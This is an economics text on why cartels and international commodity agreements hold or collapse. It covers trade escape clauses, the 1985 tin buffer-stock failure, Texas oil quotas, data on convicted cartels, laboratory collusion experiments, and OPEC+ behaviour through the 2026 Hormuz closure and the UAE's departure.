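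Bagwell and Staiger (1990), in *A Theory of Managed Trade*, modelled tariffs as a repeated game in which the volume of trade varies. A surge in imports increases what a country can gain from a tariff, because the tariff applies to more goods, but does not change the value of future cooperation. Governments can preserve the agreement by allowing higher tariffs until the surge passes. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms lower their prices together in a boom for the same reason. All the governments in the model can see the surge, so none can invent one to justify a higher tariff.

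Political pressure is harder for outsiders to observe. In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), Downs and Rocke considered governments that do not know how strongly domestic industries will demand protection. Such governments may prefer moderate penalties, heavy enough to deter routine violations but light enough that a government under exceptional pressure can break the rules and accept the punishment. On this view, the weak enforcement of the postwar trade rules was partly deliberate.

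*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) describes an escape clause that lets a government under unusual pressure suspend its obligations for a time if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance, and then return to the agreement. If the penalty is too light, governments will use the clause constantly and cooperation will be worth little, but if it is too heavy, a government in real difficulty will abandon the agreement. Accepting the penalty also shows the other governments that this one wants to stay. The institution's main job is to confirm that the government has accepted the penalty, which doesn't require the power to impose it.

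In the running example, suppose a rare emergency makes one round of overproduction worth 24 to a producer instead of the usual 9, perhaps because the extra revenue would prevent a political crisis. The producer's partner cannot tell whether the emergency is real. At δ = 0.6, the producer would defect in an emergency, because 24 is more than the future loss of 12.

A clause could allow either producer to make 9 units for one round if it first pays its partner a fee. With a fee below 9, a producer would use the clause even in normal times. With a fee above 12, a producer in an emergency would rather break the agreement than pay. A fee of 10 avoids both problems. The extra output costs the partner 18, so it still loses 8 after receiving the fee, but it keeps an agreement that would otherwise have ended.

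The range of workable fees depends on the members' patience, δ. At δ = 0.9, any fee between 9 and 72 works, but the range shrinks to nothing as δ falls toward 0.53. Escape clauses therefore work only in agreements that are already fairly secure in normal times.

The penalty for suspending a commitment can weaken over time, as it has under World Trade Organization rules. A country may restrict a surge of imports that seriously injures its industry, but it is supposed to offer the affected exporters compensation or face retaliation. Since 1995, exporters have had to wait three years before retaliating if the restriction follows the rules and imports have risen in absolute terms. The country must still investigate and demonstrate injury, but it can otherwise restrict imports for a short time with little penalty.

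The coffee agreement suspended quotas in 1986 after a price rise that every member could see, so no penalty was needed to deter misuse. Kazakhstan's overproduction had no such trigger, and repeated extensions of the deadline for offsetting it let the country exceed its limit with almost no penalty.

### Buffer stocks and swing producers

A buffer stock leaves members' output unchanged but varies how much reaches the market. Its manager buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. If A falls to 18 for one round while the producers still make 12 units, the price drops from 12 to 6. To hold it at 12, the manager must buy 6 units for 72. If a one-round boom then raises A to 30, the manager can sell those units at 12 and recover the 72, but not the cost of storage and interest.

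This works only if good and bad rounds roughly balance. If demand stays at 18, the manager has to spend 72 every round, half of what the two producers earn from their sales. If the high price attracts 3 units from outside producers, the manager must spend another 36. Members can increase this spending by insisting on a high floor price, which appeals to them because they benefit immediately and the costs come later.

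A large member, called a swing producer, can do the same job by changing its own output. Suppose A falls to 18 and one producer keeps making 6 units. The swing producer cuts its output to 3, which brings the total to the joint-profit level of 9. It earns 27 instead of the 36 it could have earned by making 6 units. At δ = 0.6, it will accept this loss of 9 for one round to protect future cooperation worth 12. If the slump is permanent, it will do better to leave, since it would earn 36 in every round without an agreement.

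A swing producer's partner can also exploit it. If the swing producer always keeps total output at 12 when A is 24, its partner can make 9 units and earn 108, leaving the swing producer with 36. A swing producer therefore has to refuse to cut its own output to offset cheating, even though it may not be able to tell cheating from weak demand. The later section on oil covers Saudi Arabia's experience in this role.

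### The tin collapse of October 1985

The International Tin Council, a London-based organisation of producing and consuming governments, ran a buffer stock from 1956. It bought tin when the price approached an agreed floor and sold tin when the price approached a ceiling. When purchases alone could not keep the price above the floor, the Council also limited members' exports.

In the early 1980s, recession reduced demand for tin, and aluminium was replacing it in drinks cans, but the council kept defending a high price. From 1982 it restricted exports, eventually by almost 40 percent, while its manager bought tin on the London Metal Exchange. He used borrowed money and forward contracts, which committed the council to pay for tin later. This let him spend more on supporting the price than member governments had provided, but left the council with debts it could repay only if the price held.

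Brazil, which had not joined the agreement, more than tripled its tin output in the first half of the decade. Bolivia, a major producer, had stayed out of the latest agreement, and the United States was selling tin from its strategic stockpile. The members' export cuts therefore let other suppliers sell more, and the council had to keep buying to hold the price up.

Exchange rates added to the pressure. The council set its price floor in Malaysian ringgit but traded in London in pounds. When the pound rose sharply against the ringgit in 1985, both the floor and the tin that the council had pledged to its lenders were worth less in pounds. On 24 October, its manager announced that he had no money left to support the price. The London Metal Exchange suspended tin trading that day, and the price fell by about half within months.

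Outside supply made the floor expensive, but the collapse was sudden because the council had borrowed to support it. The council could have lowered the floor when its stock began to grow, but borrowing let it put off that decision until its creditors would no longer lend. Member governments then refused to cover its debts, and in 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that they did not have to. The governments had benefited from the high price with little responsibility for the cost of supporting it.

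### Oil rationing in Texas

Texas limited oil production by law. After the discovery of the huge East Texas field in 1930, thousands of owners raced to pump from the same underground reservoir, since any oil they left could flow to a neighbour's well. In 1931, the price there fell to around 10 cents a barrel, and the governor sent in the National Guard to shut the wells. The following year, the legislature allowed the Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, to restrict output to what the market would buy.

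With legal penalties, a producer may comply even if it cares nothing about the future. If a regulator catches half of all breaches, a fine above 18 deters a producer that would gain 9 from defecting. A shock can increase that gain. In a boom with A = 30, defecting from a fixed quota of 6 gains 36, so the fine would have to exceed 72. The regulator can also respond by raising the quota, which doesn't require every producer to agree.

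The Railroad Commission adjusted its limit every month. It estimated demand, partly from buyers' stated purchase plans, and set the share of their permitted maximum that wells could produce. In the early 1960s, this share fell below a third for wells under full control. The commission raised it to 100 percent in 1972, when demand had caught up with capacity. By then the system had lasted about four decades, far longer than most cartels.

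Producers still found ways around the rules. Because the commission assigned quotas to individual wells, owners drilled wells they did not need, and its exemptions for low-output wells kept expensive wells running. State law also did not apply outside Texas. Large quantities of illegal "hot oil" left the state until Congress banned its shipment between states in 1935. From 1959 to 1973, the federal government limited oil imports, which kept cheaper foreign oil from replacing the oil Texas held back.

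## What cartel records and laboratory experiments show

Most cartels have had no regulator like the Texas Railroad Commission to hold them together, yet many have lasted for years. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey of cartel studies found an average life of about five years, but few cartels were close to that average because lifetimes had two peaks. Many cartels collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and some survived for decades.

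Bargaining problems and new competition, the main causes of cartel break-up in these studies, tend to occur at different times. Bargaining sometimes gets easier as members gain experience, and in some industries producers formed successive cartels, each lasting longer than the last. Competition from outsiders becomes more likely the longer a cartel lasts, because outsiders need time to respond to the high price. A cartel's survival is also an imperfect measure of its success, since some cartels existed on paper for years with little effect on prices.

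### Eighty-one convicted cartels

Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* covers 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990. Forty percent were in chemicals, and the average cartel had 7.4 members. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 29. Fewer than 10 percent lasted two years or less, so these records lack the early peak found in the survey, probably because prosecutors seldom hear of a cartel that collapses within months.

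| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other investigations, including those begun by whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of outside producers | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Competition authorities helped end about four-fifths of these cartels. Levenstein and Suslow nevertheless count the 17 amnesty cases as "natural deaths", along with those caused by cheating and outside producers. They reason that a member that wants to leave anyway will confess, because the first to confess can escape punishment. Shell, for example, asked the European Commission for leniency in March 2005, a month after members of a wax cartel had failed to agree on prices. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already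 in trouble over vitamins, gave evidence about a methionine cartel that no longer affected the price, but kept quiet about a more successful one in methylglucamine. Some members may also have confessed because they feared that a partner would do so first, which would make "natural" a less accurate description of those cases.

Levenstein and Suslow then estimated the hazard, meaning the risk that a cartel still operating at the start of a year would end during it. Their data cover 654 cartel-years. The model is

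hazard at age t = λ₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where λ₀(t) is a baseline risk that varies with the cartel's age and each x is a characteristic such as the number of members. The hazard ratio for a characteristic is e^β. A ratio of 2 means that the characteristic doubles the yearly risk, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it halves it. They estimated the model separately for antitrust deaths and natural deaths. In the second case, a cartel that the authorities broke up counts as a survivor until that date and then drops out of the data.

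The 32 natural deaths, which include the two of unknown cause, amount to a risk of about 5 percent a year. Adding antitrust deaths raises the risk to about 12 percent. A member facing this combined risk and an interest rate of 5 percent would have a yearly δ of about 0.83. Seven equal producers in the running example need a δ of only 0.70, so it is not surprising that cartels of this size could last.

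| Characteristic | Hazard ratio for natural death | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Members agreed on a compensation scheme | 0.14 to 0.18 | Yes |
| A trade association helped run the cartel | 0.20 to 0.24 | Yes |
| Members retaliated against cheating | 2.5 to 4.1 | Weakly in most versions |
| A member could not cover its interest payments | 2.9 to 3.4 | Yes, weakly in one version |
| Treasury bill rate, per percentage point | 0.76 to 0.96 | No |
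| Number of members, per extra member | 0.91 to 0.98 | No |

A third of the cartels had compensation schemes, and their yearly risk of natural death was less than a fifth of what it would have been without them. Some of this difference may arise because Levenstein and Suslow recorded whether a cartel had ever used a scheme but not when the scheme began, and a cartel that lasts longer has more time to adopt one. They also suspect that only members who already trust each other can set up compensation.

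Cartels that retaliated were more likely to break up, even though the same bias should have made retaliation look protective, since long-lived cartels also had more time to retaliate. But retaliation may be a symptom of a weak cartel rather than the cause of its end. In the pre-insulated pipe cartel, prices in major markets fell by 20 percent after the producer Løgstør rejected terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader. The members were quarreling over what the agreement should be, and they kept meeting throughout.

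Nearly every cartel threatened retaliation, but only 19 percent carried it out. Since a threat that works never has to be carried out, the hazard ratio doesn't show whether threats deter cheating. The ratio is evidence against a broad reading of Green and Porter's theory, in which price wars are routine in a well-functioning cartel. The cartels that lasted relied more on compensation.

The results on financial distress fit the example in which one producer loses patience. A cartel's risk of breaking up roughly tripled when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, while market interest rates had no detectable effect. However, such members appear in only about 4 percent of the observations, or some 20 cartel-years. Causation may also run the other way, because a cartel that has stopped raising prices may push its weakest member into distress.

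The theory also predicts that larger cartels are less stable, but Levenstein and Suslow found no effect of size, and neither did the earlier studies they cite. This may be because large groups that cannot cooperate never form a cartel. Those that do form one often rely on trade associations, which made cartels less likely to collapse on their own but more than doubled the risk that antitrust action would end them.

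### Did recessions end cartels?

*Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), an earlier version of the study, found that a fall in world output below its trend, of average size for the period, raised the risk of break-up by 48 percent, while rises above the trend had no effect. Higher interest rates seemed to make break-up less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the later version, Levenstein and Suslow concluded that neither recessions nor unexpected changes in output had a significant effect.

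The later version added nine cartels and, more importantly, separated cartels ended by antitrust action from those that ended for other reasons. The main model in the earlier version pooled the two groups, so anything that affected the chance of prosecution could look like a cause of instability. For example, in the pooled model, cartels that assigned customers or territories to each member had a 69 percent lower risk of break-up. The separate models showed that these cartels were much less likely to be ended by antitrust action, but not significantly less likely to end for other reasons. The recession result may have disappeared for the same reason, though Levenstein and Suslow do not discuss the change.

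The earlier result may also have had the wrong sign. Levenstein and Suslow defined a shortfall in output as a negative number and reported a hazard ratio of 1.0068 per unit. Taken literally, those figures mean that an average shortfall lowered the risk of break-up by 38 percent. The risk would have risen only if the regression used the shortfall as a positive number. The later version is also puzzling, because its text describes every macroeconomic effect as insignificant but its tables mark one as significant. That estimate links natural deaths to output above trend.

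So neither version is good evidence that slumps destroy cartels. World output is also a crude measure of demand for a product such as vitamin B6, and the period contained no shock on the scale of the Great Depression. Older samples did include such shocks. Suslow found that economic swings in either direction shortened the lives of cartels between the world wars. Andrew Dick found that legal American export cartels between 1918 and 1965 failed more often in downturns that members could foresee, while unexpected changes had no significant effect. Dick's result fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory that collusion is harder when firms expect demand to fall.

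### What conviction records leave out

Every cartel in the sample was caught, which distorts the average lifetime in both directions. Cartels that fail quickly rarely reach a court, and their absence makes the average too high. Prosecution also cut many cartels short, so the average understates how long they would have lasted if left alone. Interruptions made a large difference in a study of interwar cartels that Levenstein and Suslow cite. Its 71 cartels lasted 8.3 years on average, but the 28 that ended before the Second World War could interrupt them lasted only 3.7.

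Changes in enforcement also distort the data on how long cartels last. Levenstein and Suslow cite a model by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang in which tougher enforcement makes the least stable cartels collapse at once. The more stable ones remain for the authorities to catch, so the average age of the cartels they catch rises for a while. Consistent with the model, cartels that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998.

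The dates are also uncertain. Each cartel is dated from the first agreement that investigators could document until its members gave up trying to collude, so a cartel that kept meeting without raising the price still counts as active. Tensions rose among producers of organic peroxides around 1992, and the members later disagreed about whether their cartel had ended and a new one had begun.

Levenstein and Suslow left out legal cartels, including state-run ones such as OPEC, because governments also pursue economic stability and political influence. Their hazard ratios may not apply to agreements between states. Governments can compensate each other openly, which illegal cartels avoid doing. But governments may also maintain an agreement for diplomatic reasons after it has stopped restraining output.

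### Monitoring and booms in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers can set the payoffs and observe every pair of players, including those that never cooperate. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, recruited 288 students at the University of Massachusetts and paid them according to their results. Each student kept the same partner for 33 rounds and could send one message from a fixed list before the game began. In every round, each partner chose low or high output. Demand had a 60 percent chance of being medium, a 20 percent chance of being high, and a 20 percent chance of being low.

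Rojas varied what the players knew. In one version they learned the level of demand before choosing and could work out their partner's choice afterwards, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory. In another they learned the level of demand and their partner's choice only afterwards. In the third they saw only their own profit, like the firms in Green and Porter's theory. A player who complied and earned 2.1 could not tell whether demand was low and the partner had complied, or demand was medium and the partner had cheated.

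There were also two sets of payoffs, and one made defection more tempting. The table gives the share of rounds in which both players kept their output low.

| What players knew | Stronger temptation | Weaker temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Demand beforehand, partner's choice afterwards | 51% | 71% |
| Demand and partner's choice afterwards | 59% | 71% |
| Only their own profit | 31% | 41% |

Hiding the partner's choice cut cooperation by 28 to 30 percentage points. This strongly supports the claim, shared by Stigler and by Green and Porter, that agreements suffer when members cannot see who has cheated. Knowing demand in advance never increased cooperation, and with the stronger temptation it reduced it. A player who knows that demand is high can defect at the most profitable moment and gain 17, while one who does not know gains only 6.7 on average from defecting.

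Cooperation also fell in booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. Over the first 25 rounds, pairs who knew demand in advance and faced the stronger temptation cooperated 43 percent of the time when demand was high, 56 percent when it was medium and 59 percent when it was low. With the weaker temptation, the figures were 67, 73 and 77 percent.

These results are weaker evidence for a sharp threshold. Rojas chose the stronger temptation so that the gain from defecting in a boom, 17, would just exceed a future loss of 16. That calculation assumes a 25 percent chance that the game will end after each round. (Rojas also gives the chance as 20 percent, which would raise the future loss to 21.) But the players knew they would play at least 30 rounds, and five of the six booms came in the first 25. Even in round 25, defection that ended cooperation for good would have lowered a player's expected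 future earnings by at least 23. Cooperation fell in those five booms even though the compliance condition still held. The players seem to have responded to the size of the temptation, with more defecting as it grew.

The experiment offers less support for temporary price wars. When players saw only their own profit, the assumption of three-round wars correctly predicted about half of the outcomes. The assumption of permanent wars predicted 62 percent with the stronger temptation and 72 percent with the weaker one. If players cared only about their average earnings, Green and Porter's scheme could work only with the weaker temptation, yet people behaved much the same with both. Rojas notes that the scheme could work with either if players disliked risk. Players could not talk once the game had started, so they could not arrange a truce. Real cartels often can, which may be why their price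 wars end more often than those in the laboratory.

### When players know that payoffs will change

Demand in Rojas's experiment moved at random, so a boom gave no information about later rounds. In *Collusion in Growing and Shrinking Markets*, Brandts tested steady trends instead. Pairs of players competed on price while demand either grew at a constant rate or followed the same path in reverse. The best collusive price was obvious to the players. Contrary to the theory, growing demand did not make collusion easier.

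*Cooperation in stochastic games* (Kloosterman, 2020) looked at a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs could change between rounds. *Human Behavior patterns in the Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chalioti and Hunmna, 2025) describes a simple game of this kind. Each player earns 32 from mutual cooperation in a poor game and 62 in a rich one. Mutual defection earns each player 24 in either game, and defecting against a cooperator gains 20 in either. The players know which game they are in now. From the next round on, they will play one of the two permanently, with probability p that it will be the poor one.

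With permanent punishment, cooperation can last in the rich game if δ is at least 0.34, and in the poor game if δ is at least 0.71. Between those values, only the prospect of the rich game can support cooperation in the first round. A player will then comply if

20 ≤ (1 − p) × 38 × δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.5, this requires p to be at most about 0.47. The limit is the same whichever game the players are in now, because the gain from defection is 20 in both. If the chance of the poor game rises from 40 to 50 percent, cooperation should therefore stop at once, before anyone's payoffs have changed.

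Kloosterman found that people with enough experience did cooperate more in the versions of the experiment where expectations about the future supported it. This result fits the theory better than Brandts's does. But people relied more on their partner's past behavior than the theory predicts. In particular, they often kept cooperating after the payoffs changed to a game in which no equilibrium could support cooperation.

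Chalioti and Hunmna replaced the people with a learning program, which they trained in matches against strategies from a library of more than 230. The program switched from cooperation to defection more often as the poor game became more likely, but it still cooperated more than half the time at most values of p. Simple learning from past rewards can therefore produce some of the same persistence, although people may persist for a different reason.

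Kloosterman's finding suggests that an agreement can outlast the conditions that made it stable, at least for a time. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments, cooperation that no equilibrium supported declined as players gained experience, which suggests that such an agreement may eventually break down. Survival soon after a shock therefore does not show that an agreement will last.

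## Oil production limits under price shocks, 1986 to 2026

OPEC has survived every oil shock since its members adopted quotas in 1982, but it has not always restrained output. For most of 2016 it had no production ceiling, and for much of 2026 its Gulf members could not export enough oil to reach their quotas.

### How OPEC+ sets and measures quotas

OPEC+ sets each member's quota by subtracting agreed cuts from that member's baseline, so a higher baseline usually brings a higher quota. At the start of 2026, most of the group was under a cut totaling about 2 million barrels a day, and a smaller group had added another 1.65 million in 2023. Ministers from all member states set the baselines, while a core of seven members (eight until the United Arab Emirates left) adjusts output from month to month.

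In 2020 the group based most quotas on output in October 2018, and gave Saudi Arabia and Russia equal baselines of 11 million barrels a day. Past output is easy to look up, but quotas based on it force members that have since expanded to leave their new capacity idle. The review of production capacity was meant to fix this. Dourian's *The UAE Splits From OPEC* explains that quotas would reflect members' investment, and outdated claims would lose their value.

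The American firm doing most of the assessments will not cover members under sanctions. Argus Media reported that a firm from another country would assess Russia and Venezuela, and that Iran's capacity would be set at its average output from August to October 2026. OPEC+ approved this method before the war with Iran began, so Iran's baseline came to depend on its wartime output.

Members report their own output, but OPEC judges compliance from the estimates of outside firms, which it calls secondary sources. According to *Iraq Refuses To Accept OPEC+ Assessment Of Its Production Capacity* (Geiger, 2026), Iraq reported 4.888 million barrels a day for October 2026, while the secondary sources estimated 4.491 million and its quota was 4.431 million. A member that cheats would normally report too little, but Iraq was asking for a larger baseline at the time, and high output supported its case.

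### Does OPEC restrain output?

Economists have debated since the 1980s whether OPEC acts as a cartel. In *OPEC Behavior* (1985), James Griffin found that a model of partial market sharing fitted all eleven members he examined. James Smith warned in *Inscrutable OPEC?* (2005) that most such tests had little power to distinguish between kinds of behaviour. His own tests placed OPEC somewhere between a smoothly working cartel and a set of independent rivals, with much of its effort spent on reaching agreement.

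Jeff Colgan's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) makes the best-known case that OPEC does not restrain its members' oil production. Colgan found that members exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time between 1982 and 2009, and that joining OPEC did not lead countries to produce less. He argues that OPEC is a political club whose members enjoy the prestige of seeming to control the oil market. Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera reached a similar conclusion in 2011, using a switching model like the one Porter had applied to the railroads. They found some episodes of collusion between 1974 and 2004, but found that prices overall were no higher than independent producers would have charged.

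A member can exceed its quota and still produce less than it would alone, so frequent overproduction does not show that quotas fail to restrain output. If the two producers in the running example have quotas of 6 but always make 7, they break the agreement in every round and still earn 70 each, compared with 64 without it. Measuring a quota's effect requires knowing how much the member would have produced without one, which nobody can observe while it remains a member.

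On an intermediate view, the restraint is real but Saudi Arabia provides most of it. Saudi Arabia has usually held more spare capacity than any other member, and it has sometimes cut production alone, as it did by a million barrels a day in July 2023. If this view is right, the stability of the agreement depends largely on one government's willingness to keep limiting its output. The main evidence for this view is the price collapse of 1986.

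| Episode | Approximate price before, and at its extreme | Restraint ended | Restraint returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $30, $10 | Late 1985 | December 1986 |
| 1997–98 | $20, $10 | November 1997 | March 1998 to March 1999 |
| 2014–16 | $115, $28 | November 2014 | November and December 2016 |
| 2020 | $50, $19 | 6 March | 12 April |
| 2026 | $71, $118 | March, when exports were blocked | Not by the end of November |

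### 1986: the swing producer gives up

After the price rises of the 1970s, consumers burned less oil and new fields opened in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. OPEC tried to defend its price by selling less. From 1983 Saudi Arabia acted as swing producer, making whatever cuts the other members did not. Several of those members exceeded their quotas or offered hidden discounts. Saudi output fell from nearly 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 2.5 million in August 1985.

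That autumn Saudi Arabia stopped defending the price. It began to sell crude under netback contracts, which guaranteed refiners a margin by tying the price of the crude to what they earned from their products. Buyers returned, other exporters copied the terms, and by the following summer oil cost about $10 a barrel.

Saudi Arabia's position by 1985 is the clearest real case of the exploited swing producer. Its partners had no reason to change while it kept cutting its output to make room for theirs. In the running example, a producer that always does this earns 36, when it could have earned 64 with no agreement.

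The price war was expensive for Saudi Arabia too. Its output rose from about 3.4 million barrels a day in 1985 to 4.9 million in 1986, but the average price almost halved, so the value of what it produced fell by about a quarter. In return, it got a better agreement, with a fixed quota instead of the duty to absorb other members' excess production. The agreement, which OPEC reached in December 1986, set a ceiling of 15.8 million barrels a day and a target price of $18 a barrel, but Iraq rejected its quota.

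Bernhardt and Rastad cite 1986 as evidence for their theory that states cheat when they badly need revenue. The theory may fit the smaller members, which had been cheating for years, but it fits Saudi Arabia less well, since that country had large financial reserves and gave up revenue in the short run.

### 1997–98: a higher ceiling in a falling market

In November 1997, at a meeting in Jakarta, OPEC raised its ceiling by about 10 percent, to 27.5 million barrels a day. Venezuela was pumping far above its quota as it opened its fields to foreign companies, and Saudi Arabia was no longer willing to lose sales to it. The Asian financial crisis was already spreading, and demand in the region stopped growing just as the extra oil arrived. By December 1998, Brent crude, the international benchmark, had fallen below $10 a barrel.

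Bernhardt and Rastad count this as OPEC's other great production war, but the timing fits their theory poorly. Ministers raised the ceiling when oil still sold for about $19 a barrel and few of them expected a slump, so the need that came later cannot have prompted the decision. A misjudgement of demand, combined with an unresolved dispute about Venezuela's overproduction, explains the decision better.

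Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Mexico, which is not an OPEC member, agreed on a first round of cuts in March 1998, and a second followed in June, but prices kept falling. A third round in March 1999 raised prices, helped by the recovery in Asia and by Venezuela's new president, Hugo Chávez, who supported quotas, unlike the previous government, which had wanted to produce more. By the end of the year oil was back to about $25 a barrel. Restraint returned partly because one member's preferences had changed, whereas the repeated-game models treat preferences as fixed.

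### 2014–16: holding output to stop outsiders

Between 2010 and early 2015, American crude output rose from about 5.5 to 9.6 million barrels a day, mostly from shale. Brent fell from $115 a barrel in June 2014 to below $80 by late November, when OPEC met and left its production ceiling unchanged. The Saudi oil minister, Ali al-Naimi, argued that low-cost producers should not cut output to protect high-cost ones. A year later OPEC dropped the ceiling. Brent fell below $30 in January 2016, and Saudi output rose to about 10.5 million barrels a day that year.

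No member had secretly cheated. The Saudi reasoning is closer to the earlier example of the new mine, in which restraint stops being worthwhile once a high price brings in outside supply. Behar and Ritz, in *OPEC vs US Shale* (2017), modelled the choice between tolerating high-cost rivals and squeezing them out. They found that faster shale growth, weaker demand and less cohesion within OPEC could each make it rational to switch suddenly to squeezing rivals out.

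But shale was a poor target for this strategy because a shale company can drill a new well within months of a price recovery, whereas an abandoned mine may stay closed for decades. American output fell by only about a million barrels a day from its peak, and the surviving companies cut their costs. Meanwhile, Saudi Arabia's foreign reserves shrank by about $200 billion. In November 2016, OPEC agreed to cut 1.2 million barrels a day, and in December Russia and ten other non-members promised to cut 558,000 more, beginning the alliance known as OPEC+. Indonesia, which had rejoined OPEC less than a year before, suspended its membership rather than take a share of the cut.

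### March and April 2020: five weeks without an agreement

Everyone could see that the pandemic had reduced demand for oil. On 6 March 2020, Saudi Arabia wanted OPEC+ to cut another 1.5 million barrels a day, and Russia refused. The existing cuts were due to expire at the end of the month, so the refusal left the group with no limits from April. Saudi Arabia cut its prices the next day and announced that it would supply a record 12.3 million barrels a day. Brent crude fell 24 percent on 9 March.

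Saudi Arabia started the 2020 price war to punish Russia's open refusal to cut production, so there was none of the uncertainty about cheating that is central to Green and Porter's theory. The price war ended within weeks. On 12 April, after President Trump had pressed both governments to settle, the OPEC+ members agreed to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest cut in their history. Mexico held out for a smaller share of the cut and got one.

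Farrell and Maskin's argument about renegotiation fits these five weeks well, since both sides were losing money and could talk. Limited storage also made agreement easier. World demand in April was down by roughly a fifth and tanks were filling, so producers would soon have had to shut wells anyway and gave up little revenue by promising cuts. Prices kept falling for another week, with Brent reaching about $19, before the cuts took effect and demand began to recover.

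### The closure of Hormuz, 2026

The next shock, in the other direction, began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The table shows output before and after, in millions of barrels a day, from *UAE calls time on Opec to chart its own path* by Halabi, Itayim and Calik.

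| Member | Output, February | Output, March | Quota, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.88 | 7.00 | 10.10 |
| Russia | 9.00 | 9.32 | 9.57 |
| Iraq | 4.23 | 1.70 | 4.27 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.53 | 1.90 | 3.41 |
| Kuwait | 2.59 | 1.17 | 2.58 |
| All 18 members with quotas | 36.68 | 27.84 | 36.74 |

In March these members produced 8.9 million barrels a day less than their combined target, and almost none of that shortfall was voluntary. For the same reason, spare capacity no longer showed how much oil the cartel was holding back, as it usually does. The National's *Abu Dhabi's oil breakaway from Opec in charts* put the group's sustainable capacity at 48 million barrels a day and its March output at 35.24 million, and attributed the gap partly to cuts made since 2022. But Halabi and colleagues, who also count members without quotas, reported that output had dropped by more than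 9 million barrels a day in a single month, and most of the unused capacity was stuck behind the strait.

The core OPEC+ members still raised their targets every month from April until September, according to Xinhua's *OPEC+ to pause oil output increase in October* (2026). The Business Times reported that by then they had reversed the entire 2023 cut of 1.65 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia's quota rose from 10.103 to 10.478 million barrels a day, while its actual output was far lower.

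Increases like these were easy to agree on because they let almost no member produce more at the time. But when exports recovered, members would be free to pump more than before the war without having negotiated how the market would absorb the extra oil.

Gulf oil supply had partly recovered by October. Saudi Arabia reported output of 10.563 million barrels a day, slightly above its quota, but supplied only 9.203 million to the market and stored the rest, according to UA.News' *Saudi Arabia raises oil production by 26% in October*. Gulf exports that month were 26 percent below their pre-war level, and crude exports alone were 18 percent below, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Tribune's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026*. These figures do not support the description of Gulf flows as back at pre-war levels in NDTV Profit's *OPEC+ Delays Decisions On Output,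 Capacity At Key Meeting*.

Brent settled near $118 on 30 October, then fell to $90.84 by 27 November, according to the Associated Press article *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

### Why the United Arab Emirates left

On 28 April, with the strait still closed, the UAE announced it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, after 59 years. Its energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, said he had not discussed the decision with Saudi Arabia beforehand, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's Opec exit signals a decisive move toward production flexibility* (2026).

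The UAE had already raised this grievance in 2021, when it resisted a Saudi-led plan to extend the pandemic cuts because its quota took no account of its new capacity. It won a higher baseline and stayed, but kept adding capacity. Its capacity grew by nearly 40 percent in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, according to The National. Its quota was about 3.4 million. The UAE first studied leaving around the beginning of 2019, when Qatar left, according to Cook's *Why the UAE Walked Out on OPEC*.

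Whether the UAE's limit was unfair compared with Iraq's depends on the figure for the UAE's capacity. The UAE could use 70 percent of its stated capacity, while Iraq's quota was 87 percent of the capacity the consultants later assessed. But Khaleej Times put the UAE's capacity at about 4 million barrels a day, and on that figure the UAE could use 85 percent, close to Iraq's share.

The UAE may have left during the war because it had less to lose by leaving while exports were blocked. Its extra oil could not push the price down while the strait was closed, and Saudi Arabia could not retaliate by flooding the market. A rough calculation shows how much Saudi retaliation could matter. Suppose the UAE had left in peacetime and raised its output from 3.41 to 4.85 million barrels a day, that the world produced 105 million, and that each extra 1 percent of supply lowered the price by 10 percent.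 Saudi Arabia could then have kept to its quota of 10.1 million or raised output to its stated capacity of 12 million.

| Peacetime outcome | Price | UAE revenue | Saudi revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE stays | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| UAE leaves, Saudi Arabia keeps its quota | 86 | 123 | 86 |
| UAE leaves, Saudi Arabia produces 12 million | 68 | 97 | 81 |

On these assumptions, leaving would have raised the UAE's revenue by almost a quarter, and full Saudi retaliation would have just cancelled the gain. The calculation ignores production costs and what other members might do. Retaliation would also have left Saudi Arabia poorer than accepting the exit, so the threat was credible only if Saudi Arabia cared about deterring the next member from leaving. By late April, Saudi Arabia was temporarily unable to carry out the threat. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Iran Conflict Brief*, the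 oil investor Yasser Elguindi guessed that it could produce perhaps 8 million barrels a day at most, well under its own quota.

The UAE's minister confirmed half of this explanation. He said in a television interview, quoted by Dourian, that it was the right time to leave because "it will have a minimum impact on the price" and on the UAE's friends in OPEC. He did not mention retaliation, but he would have been unlikely to admit it if it was a factor. The National found that the market barely reacted to the announcement, as he had predicted. Brent was above $111 that day and $118 the next. Oil for delivery in December, by which time the strait might have reopened, had risen from $76 to $88 in two weeks. Traders were evidently more worried about the war than about Emirati oil, although the war may have hidden a smaller effect from the UAE's exit.

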